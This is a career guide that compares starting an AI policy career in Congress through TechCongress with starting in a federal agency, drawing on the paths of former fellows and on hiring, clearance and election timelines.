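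Seeyew Mo advised Senator Mark Warner of Virginia on cybersecurity and national security as a 2022 fellow. Soon afterwards he became an Assistant National Cyber Director in the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, and he testified in that role at a U.S. House hearing during the 2023–24 Congress. While at the White House, he ran the national strategy for training and recruiting cybersecurity workers, according to Cambridge Global Advisors' *Seeyew Mo*. HSToday's *Seeyew Mo Joins Cambridge Global Advisors as Senior Advisor* reports that he now advises that consultancy and a Maryland state cybersecurity programme.

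Few fellows should expect to rise that fast. Mo had already led engineers at Salesforce, earned a master's in public administration at Harvard and run a voter-outreach campaign in Texas, according to TechCongress' *Seeyew Mo*.

Anna Lenhart has worked in both branches and at a university. She led an AI ethics initiative in IBM's federal consulting division before joining the 2020 class. In a podcast extract posted by TechCongress, Lenhart said she had expected to work on automated decision systems. Instead, someone introduced her to Representative David Cicilline's antitrust team, which was investigating the power of the largest technology companies. She soon saw that her expertise applied there, because automated systems carried out much of the conduct the team was investigating.

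Representative Lori Trahan hired Lenhart as a senior legislative assistant in early 2021, according to TechCongress' *Politico's Morning Tech*. Lenhart later became a policy fellow at George Washington University and then a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, in the order listed in re:publica's *Anna Lenhart*. She returned to the university after the White House, according to Stand Together's *Anna Lenhart*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anna Lenhart* now lists her as an independent scholar and a doctoral candidate at the University of Maryland.

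Houed, Mo and Lenhart all worked for Democrats in Congress and then served in the Biden administration. Party ties mattered in the office Mo joined. Before Mo arrived, the White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director Announces Appointments Made Since Its Establishment* (2022) introduced 17 appointees, three of whom had come straight from the staffs of Democratic representatives. One of them, Nicholas Leiserson, had spent more than a decade with Jim Langevin, the main author of the law that created the office. Leiserson was never a TechCongress fellow, but a fellow can acquire the same two advantages he had, knowledge of the agency's subject and a record with the president's party.

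Horizon fellows have found government jobs too. The Washington Examiner described one who worked at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. Both received offers to continue working in government.

### Think tanks and other work

B Cavello now directs work on emerging technologies at Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank. Cavello's career in AI policy began before the 2021 fellowship with Senator Ron Wyden. Cavello had already worked on AI at IBM and led research on fairness, transparency and labour at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, according to Aspen Digital's *B Cavello*.

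Crystal Grant, a geneticist, used the fellowship year to change fields. Grant investigated racial bias in medical devices and clinical algorithms as a fellow with Senator Elizabeth Warren in 2020, and later joined the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, to study how AI affects biosecurity.

Lars Schönander already worked at a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, and wanted to see policy from the inside. On the staff of the Senate Small Business Committee, he helped trace companies with risky foreign ties that had taken federal research money. Afterwards he was admitted to an MBA program at Dartmouth, which he credits partly to his time in Congress, and planned to go into manufacturing.

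Julie Lin nearly went back to engineering. She had built laptops and headsets at Microsoft, and joined the 2022 TechCongress class without knowing what policy meant. In Congress she missed making a product from start to finish, and found few ways to measure whether her policy work was having any effect. Since then she has advised non-profits and foundations on technology policy and, with another TechCongress alum, has started building a tool that maps who influences legislation.

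### How fellows find the next job

The host office is the obvious first place to look for a job, since four of the five hires from 2025 stayed with theirs. Supervisors there have seen the fellow's work, and the fellow already knows the member's priorities. A fellow who wants to stay should tell the supervisor early.

TechCongress gathers each class halfway through the year to discuss the job search, including how to stay in Congress and how to apply to agencies. It recently expanded this session into three workshops. A career coach helps with CVs and cover letters, and the programme posts vacancies in a Slack channel and a public newsletter.

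Early-career fellows reach the halfway point around the start of June. Someone who joined an office at the end of March has been there only two months by then and may have little to show an employer. It helps to choose one subject early and produce something public on it, which a future employer can look up, unlike an internal memo. Bloomberg and Politico, for example, covered a report by Schönander's committee on foreign risks in the research programme.

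Employers elsewhere also value experience in Congress. In a testimonial on the TechCongress website, a former fellow with Senator Rand Paul called it "a huge differentiator in competitive interviews". Programmes choose favourable quotations for their own websites, but the claim is plausible for jobs that involve dealing with legislators.

Elections also affect the job search. Someone who applies in summer 2027 and starts in January 2028 will be looking for work around the November 2028 presidential election. The new president will have roughly 4,000 political posts to fill from January 2029, and newly elected members of Congress will be hiring too. If the 2028 term follows the same calendar as the 2027 term, an early-career fellow's stipend will run out by mid-November. A fellow hoping for a post in the new administration would therefore need savings to cover at least two months without pay.

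That timing is good for fellows whose party wins the White House and much less good for the others. Applicants who mainly want a political appointment may want to consider this when choosing a host office, though guessing the winner a year ahead is risky. Committee jobs, think tank jobs and career posts in agencies depend less on who wins.

### Would they have succeeded anyway?

TechCongress chooses strong applicants, many of whom would do well without a fellowship. Suppose that 90 of every 100 fellows go on to work in policy, and that 70 of 100 equally strong applicants would have done so anyway. The programme has then changed the careers of 20 people, though it can truthfully report a success rate of 90%. (These numbers are invented, because nobody has published the second one.)

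The careers above have the same problem. Mo, Cavello, Lenhart and Hebbar all had some experience of politics, policy or government before their fellowships. Lin's career is better evidence that a fellowship can change someone's direction, since a hardware engineer with no knowledge of policy would probably not have ended up advising on it otherwise. But programmes and employers mostly write about people who have done well, so applicants can't learn from these stories how often a fellowship leads nowhere.

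Shorr's *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* included no unsuccessful applicants, so it cannot compare their later careers with those of fellows. TechCongress' *Our Impact* names dozens of offices that have hosted fellows but gives no figures for where the fellows went next.

TechCongress could produce much better evidence from its own records. It interviews its strongest candidates twice, so it could follow those it narrowly rejected and compare their jobs with those of fellows one, three and five years later. It would need to combine several classes, because one class of 15 is too small for a reliable comparison. Some of the rejected candidates would have joined Horizon or AAAS instead, so the study would measure what TechCongress adds over the alternatives, which is what applicants choosing between programmes need to know.

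AAAS is better placed to compare the two branches because it sends large numbers of scientists to both. A useful study would record each fellow's branch, first job and job five years later. It would also have to record what fellows wanted at the start, since people who choose an agency may be more likely to want a government career already.

Until someone does this work, applicants can ask a programme what job each fellow in its last three classes took first after the fellowship, including those who left policy. Staff at a programme with 15 fellows a year should be able to answer from memory.

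## Congress or a federal agency: which experience to get first

The choice between starting in Congress and starting in an agency depends on what each job teaches, because nobody has measured whether people who start in one achieve more in AI policy than people who start in the other. People who spend a year in Congress learn how members write laws, set budgets and oversee agencies, while those who spend it in an agency learn how officials turn those laws into rules, tests, technical standards and purchases.

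In chip export policy, for example, committee staff can propose changes to export-control law or question officials about how they use it. Staff at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decide which chips the controls cover and where companies may send them.

### The case for Congress

Congress is easier to enter than a federal agency. Most congressional staff jobs require few formal credentials, and 80,000 Hours thinks a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two to three years. Fellows start higher up, whereas IEEE-USA InSight, published by an engineers' association, points out that people usually need connections and several years of low-paid work to become a legislative assistant, who advises members on policy. Khan calls the TechCongress year "a master's in Congress", and fellows need neither a security clearance nor government experience.

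The contacts are useful later too. 80,000 Hours thinks three years on the Hill often signal more practical knowledge of policy than three years at a think tank. Staff often move to the executive branch, according to 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing*. Its example is George Tenet, a legislative assistant who eventually became Director of Central Intelligence, though few people should expect to rise that high.

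The most lasting drawback of working in Congress is the party label. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, ties to one party, even donations, effectively limit people to that party for many jobs. The label matters most for political appointments. The law requires agencies to fill career posts on merit, though some analysts think the Trump administration has introduced political vetting for those too. Someone who wants to work for Congress without choosing a party can apply to the Government Accountability Office, whose technology team serves both parties.

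Congressional fellows also tend to cover many subjects. Jacob Christensen was studying for a master's in chemical engineering before he joined Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office, where he helped with defence, energy and foreign policy, according to the American Nuclear Society's *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms*. Such varied work is a good way to learn how government works, but it doesn't give fellows much chance to become experts in testing AI models.

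Staff often work more than 60 hours a week when Congress is in session, and much of that work goes into bills that fail. Crystal Grant, the geneticist who worked for Senator Elizabeth Warren, wrote for TechCongress about working on three bills that were never introduced. Grant had more success with oversight. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention corrected its estimate of the risk of dying from COVID for people of colour after Grant researched the agency's statistical methods.

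Fellows who want to change the law often do better with amendments than with stand-alone bills, which rarely pass. Most changes have to go into a bill that Congress feels it must pass. Joel Burke, a 2022 fellow who worked in both chambers, drafted amendments that became law as part of the annual defence bill, according to TechCongress (2025). He also remembers being told many times that an idea was impossible or had already been tried.

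### The case for an agency

Agency staff can use powers that congressional staff can only try to influence. For example, a congressional aide can ask why the government has not tested an AI model, but engineers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, can test it. CAISI evaluates American and foreign models and is developing ways to measure whether people could misuse them or lose control of them.

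80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* rates technical skill as more important in agencies and think tanks than in most congressional jobs. Agency staff may also get a security clearance, which makes them more competitive for other jobs that need one.

Agency jobs can be narrow, but some teach a good deal about Congress. One AI policy job listed on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site, involves briefing members of Congress and their staff and drafting replies to the Government Accountability Office, as well as managing AI risks.

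Agencies differ so much that it makes little sense to apply to "an agency" in general. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's *US Federal Agency Profiles* covers more than 20 agencies and White House offices and describes the Bureau of Industry and Security as increasingly central to AI policy. Its guides date from March 2024 to April 2025, so applicants should check that an office still exists before planning around it.

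80,000 Hours generally advises against starting an AI policy career in a low-level civil service job, because promotion to a senior post usually takes a long time. It makes an exception for people who already have a lot of relevant experience outside government. Prior experience is probably the most useful basis for choosing between the two routes. On that basis, most recent graduates would start in Congress, while agencies would remain an option for experienced engineers.

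### TechCongress's own test of the agency route

In 2024 TechCongress tried placing people in federal agencies. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had given agencies work on safety, security, privacy, civil rights and competition, according to the White House's *AI Talent Surge Progress Report* (2024). Agencies needed specialists to do this work.

TechCongress announced a one-time, twelve-month fellowship in federal agencies that paid $190,000, nearly twice the 2027 stipend for senior fellows in Congress. It sought people with seven or more years of work or graduate study, but said that successful candidates might not meet every requirement. TechCongress would settle each fellow's agency when it made the offer, whereas fellows in Congress search for an office after they are selected. It listed Commerce, State, Homeland Security and Energy as possible agencies.

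As described, TechCongress' AI Safety Fellowship was a mostly advisory job. Fellows would research audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), prepare threat assessments, advise agency leaders and inform the automated tests that other engineers were building. TechCongress later renamed the programme the AI Security Fellowship without giving a reason, and changed little else in the description.

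TechCongress wanted to fill a gap and to show agencies that these specialists were worth hiring permanently. It had done something similar in 2020 with a digital service fellowship for Congress, and the House later created and paid for its own digital service. TechCongress said it would not run the agency programme again, so nobody can apply for it now.

Fellows were due to start in August or September 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, roughly four to six months into their twelve-month term. He also froze most civilian hiring that day, so even an agency pleased with its fellow would have struggled to create a permanent post.

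TechCongress normally announces its fellows by name and office, but its page for this programme lists no fellows or host agencies. Christina You, a former intern, mentions only that TechCongress launched it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many people served, or whether anyone stayed after the order was revoked. The General Services Administration disclosed more about a similar scheme in 2024, when it named its new AI-focused Presidential Innovation Fellows and their agencies, which included the departments of Justice, Defense, State and Energy.

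Some of the government's AI work continued after the revocation. The Trump administration renamed Biden's AI Safety Institute as CAISI and kept it testing models, and it has renewed efforts to spread AI through the executive branch, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. A person testing models could have kept doing that work, while someone hired only to carry out the order could have lost their main task when it was revoked.

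Applicants should therefore ask whether a job depends on a law or only on a president's order. A House bill would establish CAISI in law, according to the text on Bill Sponsor. Even then, its work would depend on funding from Congress.

### How agency hiring has changed since 2025

Agencies were slow to hire even before Trump returned to office. *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent*, from rebuilding.tech, reports that agencies often take six to nine months to fill critical technical roles, while technology companies can hire in weeks.

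The administration then limited hiring further with a freeze that made exceptions for national security. In October 2025 an executive order replaced the freeze with a system in which committees of senior officials approve most new hires. New employees are also the easiest to dismiss, because they are usually on probation for their first year or two. In February 2025 agencies fired thousands of people who were still on probation.

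That month Trump also ordered the end of the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which had for decades been a standard way into agencies for people with new graduate degrees. 80,000 Hours' guide to government careers still lists it, so applicants may want to check that a recommended programme still exists before planning around it.

The main new route is the US Tech Force, which the Trump administration announced in December 2025 to bring about 1,000 technologists into agencies for two years. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, urged Congress to authorise the Tech Force in law. Without such a law, a future president could end it as easily as Trump ended the older programme. The institute also proposed higher pay for technical staff and a reserve of technologists who could help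 the government without interrupting their private careers.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so engineers can look for its vacancies through NIST as well as on USAJOBS. They can also bypass much of the normal hiring process through a fellowship. AAAS sends most of its fellows to the executive branch, and Horizon has a track for executive branch placements.

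Working for a contractor is another way into government. Research organisations such as RAND do technical and policy work for agencies, and people often move between them and government. Contractors do their own hiring, though some of their jobs also require a security clearance.

### How long each route takes

A security clearance can take from a few months to more than a year to get. Most White House jobs require one, as do many agency jobs in defence, intelligence and foreign policy. Only US citizens can get one, and past drug use or worrying foreign ties can make getting one harder.

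The timeline below compares two people who begin planning in December 2026. It assumes that an agency takes six to nine months to hire, that a clearance then adds a year, and that the congressional fellow is on the senior track and applies to agencies in September 2028.

| Date | Congress first | Agency first |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Prepares an application | Applies to agencies |
| Summer 2027 | Applies to TechCongress | Starts a job that needs no clearance (June–September) |
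| January 2028 | Begins the fellowship | Already in an agency |
| Summer 2028 | Works in a host office | Starts a job that needs a clearance (June–September) |
| December 2028 | Finishes the fellowship | In an agency |
| March–June 2029 | Starts an agency job that needs no clearance | In an agency |
| March–June 2030 | Starts an agency job that needs a clearance | In an agency |

Someone who applied to an agency today and waited nine months would still start about four months before the next TechCongress class, so slow hiring is a weaker objection to agencies than it seems. The delay is worse for fellows who want to move to an agency after the fellowship, because their stipends stop while they wait.

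These dates are rough. An agency may start the clearance early or let someone begin unclassified work, and many applicants will need to apply more than once to get an offer.

### If the key decisions come soon

In November 2025, 80,000 Hours advised people who expect the most important decisions about AI to come within three to five years to avoid long degrees and get into government quickly, through a fellowship such as TechCongress or Horizon or an ordinary job in Congress. That period would end between November 2028 and November 2030.

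A fellow who starts in January 2028 would be in Congress for at least ten months of that period. If the fellow then wanted an agency job that requires a clearance, the slowest path in the table would end in spring 2030. By then the three-year window would have closed, and the five-year window would have only five to eight months left. People who expect early decisions should therefore apply directly for the kind of job they want to be in when those decisions come, rather than spend a year in Congress just to prepare for an agency.

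The choice also depends on which branch will make the decisions. 80,000 Hours argues that more policy now comes from the executive branch, and that the White House can respond to a crisis in hours. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) warns that the government has no quick way to hire outside experts and get them security clearances in an AI crisis, when days matter. The first experts to help will therefore probably be those who already work in government.

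Congress can also move fast after a shock. It passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Aides who already knew the subject would have had a much better chance of shaping that law than anyone hired afterwards.

80,000 Hours thinks some investment in skills and contacts is often worthwhile even on a short deadline, unless people are highly confident that AI as capable as humans will arrive by 2027 or earlier. It also finds that people more often overestimate than underestimate how long they need to become useful.

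### An engineer with nine years' experience who wants to test AI models

This engineer should try agencies first, because Congress does not test models and nine years of relevant work should be enough to enter an agency above the junior grades. The engineer could apply to CAISI, the Energy Department and contractors in December 2026 and might start by September 2027.

At each interview, the engineer should ask how much of the job is testing, because an agency post for a technical expert can easily turn into an advisory one, as the duties of the 2024 fellowship show. Other useful questions are who pays for the post and whether the work would continue under a new president in January 2029.

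If the engineer has no offer by June 2027, they can apply to TechCongress as a senior fellow and, later that summer, to Horizon's executive-branch track. They will have lost little except time on the earlier applications.

A year in Congress would make more sense if the engineer decided that the main obstacle was the law. If companies refused to give CAISI access to their models before release, for example, better tests would not solve the problem, but Congress could require access. The House science committee oversees NIST, so a fellow there could work on CAISI's powers and budget, then later return to testing with a better idea of what the law allows.

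### A graduate with three years' experience who wants to write law

This graduate should start in Congress. A junior agency job would teach them how officials apply laws, but they would have little part in drafting bills and might wait many years for a senior post. They have enough experience for TechCongress's early-career track and perhaps for Horizon's better-paid congressional track.

The next TechCongress class starts in January 2028, and waiting for it would waste most of 2027. The graduate should apply for ordinary staff jobs now, especially if they are a Democrat, since Democratic committee staffs will be hiring in January 2027. A junior job might mean answering phones, so leaving it for a fellowship with real policy work could still be worthwhile.

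The graduate should choose a member whose committee handles a bill that Congress passes every year. The armed services committees write the annual defence bill, usually in spring and summer, when a fellow would be in the office. Congress normally passes it in December, after an early-career fellowship has ended, so the graduate may miss the final negotiations unless the office hires them.

If the graduate would be just as happy writing binding rules, such as the details of chip export controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security is a good alternative. They should still try to enter through a fellowship to avoid starting at the bottom of the civil service.

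### Questions that settle the choice

- What do you want to change? Choose Congress for a law or a budget, and an agency for a test, a rule, a standard or a purchase.
- Could you enter an agency above the junior level? If not, Congress will probably give you responsibility sooner.
- Are you willing to work openly for one party? If not, look at career posts in agencies or at the Government Accountability Office.
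- Will the job you eventually want need a clearance? If so, apply early for a post that comes with one, because a year at TechCongress doesn't.
- Would the agency's work continue if the president changed or revoked an order? If nobody there can tell you, keep looking.
- When could you actually start? An agency offer for 2027 may be better than a fellowship you haven't yet won for 2028.
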